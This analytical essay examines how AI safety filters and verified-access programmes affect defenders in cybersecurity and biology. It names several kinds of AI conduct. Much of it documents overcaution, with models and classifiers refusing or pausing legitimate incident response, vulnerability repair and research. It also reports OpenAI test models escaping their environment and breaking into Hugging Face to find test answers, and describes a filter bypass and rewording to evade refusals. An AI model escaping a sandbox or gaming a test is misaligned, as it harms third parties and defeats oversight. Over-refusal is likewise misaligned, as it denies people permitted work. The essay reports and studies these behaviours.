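Anthropic's August update cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent. The company expected the update to help most with everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. It also expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks. Countermeasure developers may have gained very little, because the subjects they work on stayed restricted.

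Suppose the filter had been blocking 100 requests a day, 10 of them from professional researchers. If the update removed 85 of the other 90 blocks, 15 would remain. The researchers' share would rise from a tenth to two thirds, even though the filter treated their requests the same as before.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. This was probably the August improvement again, not a second cut of the same size, because Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

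The change in cybersecurity was newer. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions per session. At that rate, a responder whose sessions had averaged five interruptions would still average two.

### A separate count of defensive work

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports on defensive work separately. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The benign work covered by Anthropic's policy includes secure coding, repairing known flaws, incident response, containment and defensive configuration. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of the defensive sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

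Anthropic also measured blocks on searches for unknown flaws, separating searches of source code from searches of compiled programs. It considers source code searches mainly defensive, because attackers often don't have the source code, and thinks attackers are more likely to search compiled programs. Fable 5.1 allows source code searches but blocks searches of compiled programs for ordinary users. It blocked source code searches less often than Fable 5 did, and about as often as Opus 5 did at launch.

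This policy helps a company check its own software but not a hospital that wants to check a supplier's program without having the source code. The hospital's request is legitimate, but blocking it would not be an error under Anthropic's rules.

Measuring blocks on defensive sessions is much more informative than averaging over all traffic. But the sample came from people who were still using Claude for security work, so anyone who had given up after repeated blocks would be missing. Some users do seem to have been looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

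Counting only purely defensive sessions also leaves out some of the most disputed work. For example, a session in which an engineer repairs a flaw and then attacks a test machine to check the repair may not count. The AI grader applied Anthropic's policy, so the result measures how well the filter follows that policy, not whether the policy gives defenders what they need.

#### Low over-refusal in a model with a strict filter

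System cards also report a different kind of over-refusal, which readers could easily mistake for the filter's error rate. As with Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests in its standard tests. Because Mythos 5.1 is the version with looser safeguards, this result mostly reflects the model's own refusals, not the filter's blocks. In June, Anthropic had reported "very low rates of over-refusal" in similar tests while Fable 5's filter was blocking almost all biology.

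### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented account of a blocked defender comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the agent was a combination of OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full abilities. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

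Hugging Face's security staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They used AI models to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

#### What the models refused

The staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face did not name the providers in its first statement, on 16 July, and wrote that the attempt "did not work".

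Its technical report of 27 July was more specific and slightly milder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said that they "refused a large part of that work", so some of the requests presumably succeeded. PromptArmor quotes the same report's complaint that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart as if it were launching one.

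OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact, but didn't mention the refusals in its statement. The evidence for the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which benefits when people use open-weight models. Its account is still credible because it fits what other security specialists had reported about Fable in June, and because Hugging Face added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

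Anthropic treats this kind of work as benign, so most of the refusals were probably mistakes by its own standard. They came about two weeks after Anthropic introduced the classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, and that classifier may have contributed. But Opus refused some of the work too, so the classifier can't explain every refusal, and Fable's automatic switch to Opus may have been little help.

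#### What Hugging Face used instead

Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the agent's encrypted code. The final reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

Running the model in-house also kept the agent's data, including the credentials it had taken, on Hugging Face's systems. Some responders would prefer this even if commercial models never refused them.

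#### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face did not say how long the switch took. It said that using AI let it complete in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so the delay was probably short compared with doing the work by hand. The refusals did not delay the discovery of the break-in, because the company's AI-assisted monitoring had already detected it. Neither Hugging Face's first statement nor OpenAI's describes any extra damage from the refusals.

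In its August commentary, Cisco Talos wrote that the switch had delayed the response, but it did not say by how long. It used the incident to argue that safeguards impose a "safety penalty" on defenders, who lose time, but not on adversaries.

The incident is good evidence for the first half of that argument but poor evidence for the second. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". That was nearly true, but only because an AI company had deliberately removed the restrictions from its own models, so the case doesn't show how easily a criminal can get equivalent help.

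Cisco Talos is more convincing about what other organisations would do. It doubts that most could replace a commercial model during an emergency, as Hugging Face did, and suggests preparing a substitute in advance. For example, software could detect refusals and automatically send those prompts to a model the organisation controls. An organisation could also rent computing capacity for such a model, or an industry group could run one for its members. Each option costs money, and a shared model could be overloaded if an attack hit the whole industry.

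After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders.

### Blocks in everyday work

Most accounts involve smaller losses. In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, Ounapuu (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was developing. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped the work before he had finished. He completed the job with open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the result.

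Repairing a known flaw in one's own software is benign under Anthropic's policy, so the block looks like a mistake. Ounapuu doesn't say which model he was using or exactly which step triggered the safeguard. If it was his attempt to prove the flaw was exploitable, his case under the policy is weaker. He posted in November, more than two months after Anthropic reported fewer blocks on this kind of repair, so the improvement had not removed the problem. He chose not to apply for an exemption, which would have required a wait and an identity check.

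The other accounts concern biology. A researcher responding to the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help choosing which parts of the virus a vaccine should target. ChatGPT and Claude withheld some of the information. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher is now ready to test the resulting designs.

The researcher did not publish the requests, so nobody else can check whether the three models received the same ones. The designs also may not work. Vaccine design falls within virology, which Anthropic restricts on purpose, so even a more accurate filter might have blocked this researcher. The block also seems to have prevented very little, since someone with worse intentions could have turned to DeepSeek just as easily.

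In the OpenAI forum discussion *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist describes leaving OpenAI's agent Codex to work overnight before a deadline in August. A safeguard stopped it partway through with a warning, which appeared again when the biologist asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. The biologist had reported essentially the same problem about a year earlier.

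Several other researchers replied with complaints of their own:

- A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether the acidity inside cells changes during infection with an enterovirus.
- A diabetes researcher said that the model paused for extra checking at every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests.
- A researcher with a finished manuscript could not get it proofread.
- An immunology student said that the restrictions affected half of their work.

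The virologist blamed the words "virus" and "replication". That is a reasonable guess, but users can't see what triggers a filter. The diabetes researcher's complaint fits the design of OpenAI's system, in which a slower model reviews conversations on sensitive subjects. Such a pause slows the user's work even when the answer eventually arrives, and a published block rate would not include it.

Much of this work is ordinary biology rather than defence against an attack. The complaints still matter to defenders, because a filter that interferes with diabetes research or proofreading will probably also interfere with research on dangerous pathogens.

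### Why low averages and angry defenders are compatible

One reliable account is enough to show that a safeguard can block legitimate work. The accounts also show what happened to users after they were blocked, which an average cannot. The forum biologist lost a night's work before a deadline. Ounapuu and Hugging Face lost some time but finished their work using other models.

Such accounts can't show how often blocks occur, however many there are. People whose requests succeed have no reason to post about it, and a striking complaint can spread widely before anyone checks it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports one developer's claim that the open-weight model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. The technology investor David Sacks repeated the claim while arguing against restricting American models. The claim may well be true, but it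 doesn't show how many similar repairs the American models completed.

Even a survey could mislead if its only question were whether people had ever been blocked. If each request had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being blocked, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 63 percent chance of being blocked at least once. Most heavy users could then truthfully report a block even though the safeguards allowed 99.9 percent of their requests. A useful survey would sample defenders at random, including those with no complaint, and record how many requests they had made.

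Company averages have the opposite weakness, because they combine people who are blocked constantly with people who are never blocked. Anthropic estimated that a different safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, and nearly all of the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would interfere with roughly

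0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 percent,

of what they sent. If they were much heavier users than average and sent 1 percent of the traffic, the share would be about 3 percent. Either could be a serious problem for those organisations, but almost nobody else would notice. Anthropic partly gave way after protests from researchers, who objected that the safeguard would weaken the model's answers without telling the user.

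Anthropic's averages and defenders' complaints also often refer to different filters. The 0.05 percent figure came from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 filter aimed mainly at CBRN weapons, whereas Hugging Face ran into cyber safeguards on more capable models. Anthropic and defenders may also count different events as blocks. When Opus 4.8 answers a request in place of Fable 5, that is a block to a researcher who needs the stronger model, but Anthropic considers it a far better experience than a refusal.

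Cisco Talos advises security teams to audit how often models refuse their requests. A team that records both its total requests and the number blocked can calculate its refusal rate. If it also records how long each blocked task took to finish by other means, it can estimate the delay caused by blocking, which Hugging Face did not state.

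## Giving verified defenders wider access

Anthropic runs a programme for verified defenders similar to the OpenAI programme that Hugging Face joined. In both, applicants prove who they are, describe their work and accept extra conditions, and the provider then refuses fewer of their requests. The incident responder from the opening example could apply to either. Neither programme would help the antitoxin researcher, because both cover only cybersecurity.

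OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started in April with one level of access and has had three tiers since October.

### One model, two products

Anyone can use Fable, the version of Anthropic's model with the stricter safeguards, but Anthropic decides who gets Mythos.

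In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only scheme for defenders of important software. It admitted 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. Fable 5, released a week later, blocked all dual-use cyber work, which removed the need for precise safeguards.

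The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 even to independent researchers if they have a paid plan and pass its checks. But the cyber programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a malware analyst who asked Mythos 5.2 about a toxin could still trigger the biology filter.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The lowest of the three tiers, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering and checking whether a reported flaw is real. An individual applicant shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (passwords that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, organisations must also use sign-in methods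 that resist phishing and stop using long-lived keys.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. It allows penetration testing and the development of exploits and attack tools for up to 75 users. Applicants need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of real testing work. A large company might submit a security certificate and its testers' qualifications. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or test report.

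Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application for this access with the US government. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

Some activities stay prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

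Defense Access includes work that Anthropic's own policy classes as benign, such as incident response and malware analysis. If the filter followed the policy accurately, defenders could get this help without verification. But Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its default safeguards "block most cyber work". Verification is therefore partly a way around the filter's false positives.

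### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two main tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, adds penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to models specialised in cybersecurity.

Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI warns that anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back. Organisations describe their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the account they will use.

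Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An individual defender can therefore get looser cyber safeguards on Anthropic's most capable model but not on OpenAI's. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users too.

OpenAI's contract for organisations puts much of the risk on them. OpenAI forbids them to share access with outsiders, requires them to report suspected misuse, and can suspend them at its discretion without a refund. If they break the terms and a third party suffers harm, they must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap.

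| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | Work it opens | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity, description of work, secure sign-in | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Also evidence of testing work and background checks | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
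| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Also a review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure | None |
| OpenAI Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use; a physical key for individuals | Defensive work, on some models | Not stated |
| OpenAI Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Authorized attacks, exploit development, specialised models | Not stated |

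### Verified access in biology

Biologists need separate schemes. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. This could help the antitoxin researcher if their employer applied. OpenAI also has a form of trusted access for biology. The title of the forum thread in which biologists complained about blocked work names that policy as the cause.

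BioTIER's middle tier is the clearest public proposal for what verified users should be able to access. Its top tier would stay closed even to verified vaccine developers. The cyber programmes are more permissive, since Anthropic's highest access tier allows research into the most severe techniques.

The difference is justified. A bank can give a tester permission to attack its own network, and if something goes wrong, most of the damage will probably fall on the bank. Nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone an escaped pathogen might infect. A biologist who passes a check for honesty may also work in an unsafe laboratory.

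Biology has an advantage because institutions already review much of this research. An AI company could ask for proof of approval from a biosafety committee, like those in the Fink report's system, instead of judging the science from a short description. This would suit a university better than a small company or a laboratory in a country without such committees.

Under managed access, the developer decides who may use a system. Carter and Butchello's 2026 framework extends this approach to biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how they behave. Managed access can work while a tool runs on the developer's own servers, but once the developer has published the model for download, nobody can check who uses the copies.

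### What verified access has achieved

Most of the published results come from Glasswing. Mozilla has said that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that the company later fixed in one version of Firefox (Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*). By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws across all its members' work (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

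Glasswing has found far more vulnerabilities than are known to have been fixed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months. Mozilla alone reports more fixes than that, so Garrity must be using a narrower definition. Even so, the gap between discovery and repair is probably very large. Anthropic (2026) itself wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws has become easier, but somebody still has to verify them and write, test and install the patches.

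Glasswing's members are mostly large organisations that Anthropic chose, so their results may not apply to the thousands of smaller defenders who could use the newer programmes. In their guides to those programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures for applications, rejections, requests still refused after verification, or misuse by verified users. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it would sometimes turn away eligible applicants by mistake (*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*).

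GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded much more often on hacking challenges after OpenAI verified the account of Kassianik and colleagues. This is still the best evidence on refusals, but it covers only one account and one model. Anthropic counted a single case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos up to August, which is mildly reassuring, but individuals could not yet apply for Mythos then.

Outsiders could judge the programmes much better if the companies published a few more numbers, most usefully the share of legitimate requests still blocked after approval and the share of verified accounts that the company later suspended for misuse. A low suspension rate could also mean that the monitoring misses misuse, so the companies would need to test it by having their own staff pose as attackers.

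### Objections to verified access

#### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An attacker who can't pass the checks could steal an account from someone who has. OpenAI's physical keys make this much harder because a stolen password is useless without one. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a stolen API key stops working within a week, but that is still long enough for many attacks.

Neither measure does much against an intruder who controls a computer where the defender is already signed in. Anthropic requires company-controlled devices only in its two higher tiers. On its Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company can't limit it to the security staff, and an attacker has more accounts to target.

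#### Honest papers and dishonest purposes

Verifying someone's identity with a passport reveals very little about what they intend. A corrupt employee could pass every check, and so could a front company with patient owners. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

The checks can still help if they deter or exclude enough attackers. In the earlier example, the assumed pass rate for attackers was only 5 percent. If well-organised attackers passed 45 percent of the time, passing would only halve the odds that a user was an attacker, instead of cutting them by a factor of 18. Identity checks alone may therefore be fairly weak against the attackers who worry providers most.

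Evidence about a person's work is harder to fake. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Independent checks matter more now that AI can produce convincing documents. Verified users also know that the company has their name and can examine what they do, which should discourage misuse by some people whom the initial check would miss.

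#### Small organisations and poorer countries

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a broader worry about AI companies' power, since they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Large firms have certificates, compliance staff and contacts at the AI companies. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a hospital's two-person IT team may have none of these.

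Defense Access partly addresses this objection, since an individual needs only an ID, a paid plan and a description of their work. But even a subscription and a physical key cost more, relative to income, in a poorer country. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible ways to reduce diversion, but they could exclude an honest public-health laboratory or police cybercrime unit because of its government. Anthropic doesn't say which countries fail this test, so applicants can't tell in advance whether theirs does.

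A small organisation often hires an outside firm after an attack. Anthropic requires that firm to get separate approval for client work, with a target time of about a week for each service. OpenAI's rules appear more flexible, because approved staff may work on any system they have explicit permission to analyse.

Both the firm and its client could sometimes avoid the problem by using a product that gives them results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns flaws and suggested patches. The user can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and offers open-source projects free scans. This is valuable to people who need to find flaws in code, but it doesn't help a responder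 who needs to ask unexpected questions about a live intrusion.

#### Privacy

Defenders' requests can contain passwords, customer records and details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters.

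The monitoring is the main protection against a verified user who turns out to be dishonest, so it is hard to give up. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention, and it plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. Storing the data there would reduce the damage from a breach at Anthropic while leaving a record to examine. For the most sensitive investigations, some defenders will still prefer to run an open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did.

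#### Delay in an emergency

Even a two-day wait for approval is long for a hospital whose records are being encrypted. Approval can come faster. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher reports being blocked by Claude in the morning and having access by the afternoon. But Anthropic makes refused applicants wait seven days before they can reapply, and customers who reach Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five business days after approval.

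Approval doesn't always switch the access on, either. On many business accounts, an administrator must assign it to the right people. OpenAI's reduced refusals are off by default, so users who don't turn them on get the standard safeguards. In Anthropic's Red Team tier, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application. If a business account exceeds its user limit, everyone in it loses the extra access until the number of users is back within the limit.

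Defenders can avoid most of this delay by applying for access before they need it and testing it during exercises. Organisations that have never had a serious break-in are the least likely to do so. A provider could give them temporary access for a narrow set of tasks, such as explaining what a malicious program does, and complete the full checks afterwards. This is consistent with the earlier threshold, because a refusal does far more harm during an attack.

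### The June 2026 order

The US government imposed a much cruder access rule on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models were unaffected. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

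#### The government's reasons

Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. It had learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filter. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the technique let Fable write "proofs of concept", demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited. Officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

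The general concern was reasonable. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too risky to distribute widely, so public safety depended heavily on the filter. A government that learned of a bypass within days of the launch had reason to investigate quickly.

The evidence for this bypass looks weak, though. The bypass produced a demonstration for only one flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but at least one outsider reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work.

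#### The objections

The order drew an open letter from security leaders and a technical objection from Moussouris, who argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the order could harm American security by weakening allies. Attackers can enter American systems through a less secure foreign partner, and the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States too. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey feared that the order would push foreign customers towards Chinese models. Switching would take time, but even a brief shutdown could make a foreign hospital reluctant to build its defences around an American model.

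#### How it ended

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of the Commerce Secretary's letter (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

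Besides training its new classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would rate a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, or at least given both sides specific criteria to debate.

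Moussouris's prediction was largely correct. The new classifier helped settle a dispute about foreign users, but it flagged more harmless coding requests, which hindered defenders in every country.

### Nationality as an access rule

The best argument for a nationality rule is that a hostile government can force its citizens to hand over access. An ordinary identity check wouldn't detect this, because the applicant may be honest when they apply.

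But nationality is a poor guide to who will attack. Limiting access to Americans excludes most of the world's defenders, including the staff of ENISA, many of those at NATO, and a foreign engineer on an American hospital's security team. It still admits American criminals and anyone who has stolen an American's account.

If 40 percent of legitimate users are American and 20 percent of attackers could pass as American, a rule that admitted only Americans would halve the odds that a user was an attacker but turn away 60 percent of legitimate users. The check of identity and purpose in the earlier example cut those odds by a factor of 18 and turned away only 10 percent of legitimate users. These figures are invented, but the rule will do worse than the check as long as most defenders are foreign and attackers can borrow or steal American accounts.

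A nationality rule is also hard to enforce. Many companies build AI models into their own software, so the provider may never see who sends a request. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model indirectly through a sales or programming tool. Anthropic's verification programme wouldn't solve this, because it accepts a driver's licence, which usually doesn't show nationality, and for organisations it checks the business and the person applying.

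Swire thinks the government's real goal was to stop everyone from using the models, regardless of nationality. Other events fit that reading. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the administration's request, and the limit covered Americans too. The settlement over Fable 5 also didn't clearly address nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals.

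Some of the distinction by nationality survived for Mythos. The first organisations to regain access were all American, and Anthropic's international partners had to wait while it negotiated with the US government. The government still takes part in every review for Specialized Access, so a European power company that wants the deepest tests of its own grid depends partly on US consent. Anthropic also checks whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over access. This test addresses the same danger more precisely than nationality does, because it is based on where the organisation operates and who has power over it, and it would admit the foreign engineer at the American hospital.

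## Changing the answer instead of checking the user

Verified access doesn't help defenders who haven't applied, can't pass the checks or are still waiting for a decision. A provider can help them by changing how its models and filters handle a doubtful request, whoever sent it. Several such methods have done well in tests, but almost none of the tests counted protective requests separately.

### Judging the answer

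Older safety training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. An attacker can easily reword a question to avoid a refusal, and an honest user may be refused for happening to phrase one suspiciously.

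OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the model's answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a full answer to a doubtful request would score 1 for helpfulness but only 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.3. A partial answer that scored 0.6 and 1 would earn 0.6, and a flat refusal that scored 0.1 and 1 would earn 0.1. The training would therefore favour the partial answer.

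OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The new criterion suits many protective requests. For example, explaining how to treat a poisoned patient doesn't make poisoning easier.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but differed from o3 in other ways too. AI graders assessed answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and people compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The first four rows below come from the human comparison, and the last comes from AI grading of a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risk.

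| Measure | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential for harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

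On the biology prompts, the new training raised the matched model's helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale, with no loss of safety. This gain may be of little use to defenders, because a model could achieve it by replacing flat refusals, which scored 1, with general safety education, which scored 2, on half of the prompts. The set included harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, but the published scores combine them with the rest, and nobody counted defenders' requests separately.

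OpenAI still reports on safe completions, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra uses the "safe completion rate" as the main measure of how the model handles difficult prompts. The rate only measures whether the model avoided doing anything the policy forbids, so a flat refusal would presumably count as a safe completion. OpenAI assesses over-refusal separately and found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while handling harmful ones more safely.

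Defenders may see little of that improvement. OpenAI ran its main safety tests with the filters off, and in Saebo and colleagues' experiment, filters caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals.

### Whether partial answers are safe

A partial answer might still give an attacker something useful. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts to find out how often this happens. Each set presents the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a harmful purpose, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe.

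| Kind of answer to an ambiguous prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General information on the topic requested | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

General answers were no safer than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. But the models determined which prompts got general answers, and those may have been mostly the riskiest prompts. The figures therefore don't show that a general answer is more dangerous than a direct answer to the same question.

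Wording also still affected whether the models answered safely. Each ambiguous prompt had five wordings. On average, the models answered all five safely for 53 percent of prompts, all five unsafely for 21 percent, and some safely and others unsafely for 25 percent. GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, had the best combined score for safety and usefulness. But when the researchers asked it how it should handle prompts it had answered unsafely, it often correctly answered that they called for a limited answer or a refusal.

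These percentages are approximate. An AI model wrote the prompts, and four computer science students, not specialists in weapons or security, checked the grader. The grader's harm ratings for ambiguous prompts differed from the students' average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for an individual student. The harmless prompts also aren't necessarily defensive questions.

In the protein experiment by Weidener and colleagues, nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least a tenth of them. These ranged from a complete procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject, so counting them is a very poor way to measure how much they would help an attacker.

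*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method that leaves the decision to refuse in place but adjusts the model's internal activity so that the refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives. This could help a defender find another approach, but it wouldn't reduce the number of defenders refused.

A partial answer can also be safe but useless. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, counts an answer that redirects the user to a different topic as a refusal. By that standard, some of the answers counted as gains from safe-completion training may be refusals.

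### A hospital's question

Suppose several people arrive at a hospital with similar symptoms after an incident at a nearby warehouse. An emergency doctor suspects chemical exposure and asks a public AI model what to do.

A flat refusal would cost the doctor time and deny an attacker almost nothing, as with most questions about treatment.

A partial answer could explain which patterns of symptoms suggest which broad kinds of exposure. It would tell staff to protect themselves and decontaminate patients before bringing them inside, and advise the doctor to call a poison centre and the public-health authority. The referral also allows a check on who is asking that the model can't do itself, since a specialist at the poison centre can question the doctor or call the hospital back.

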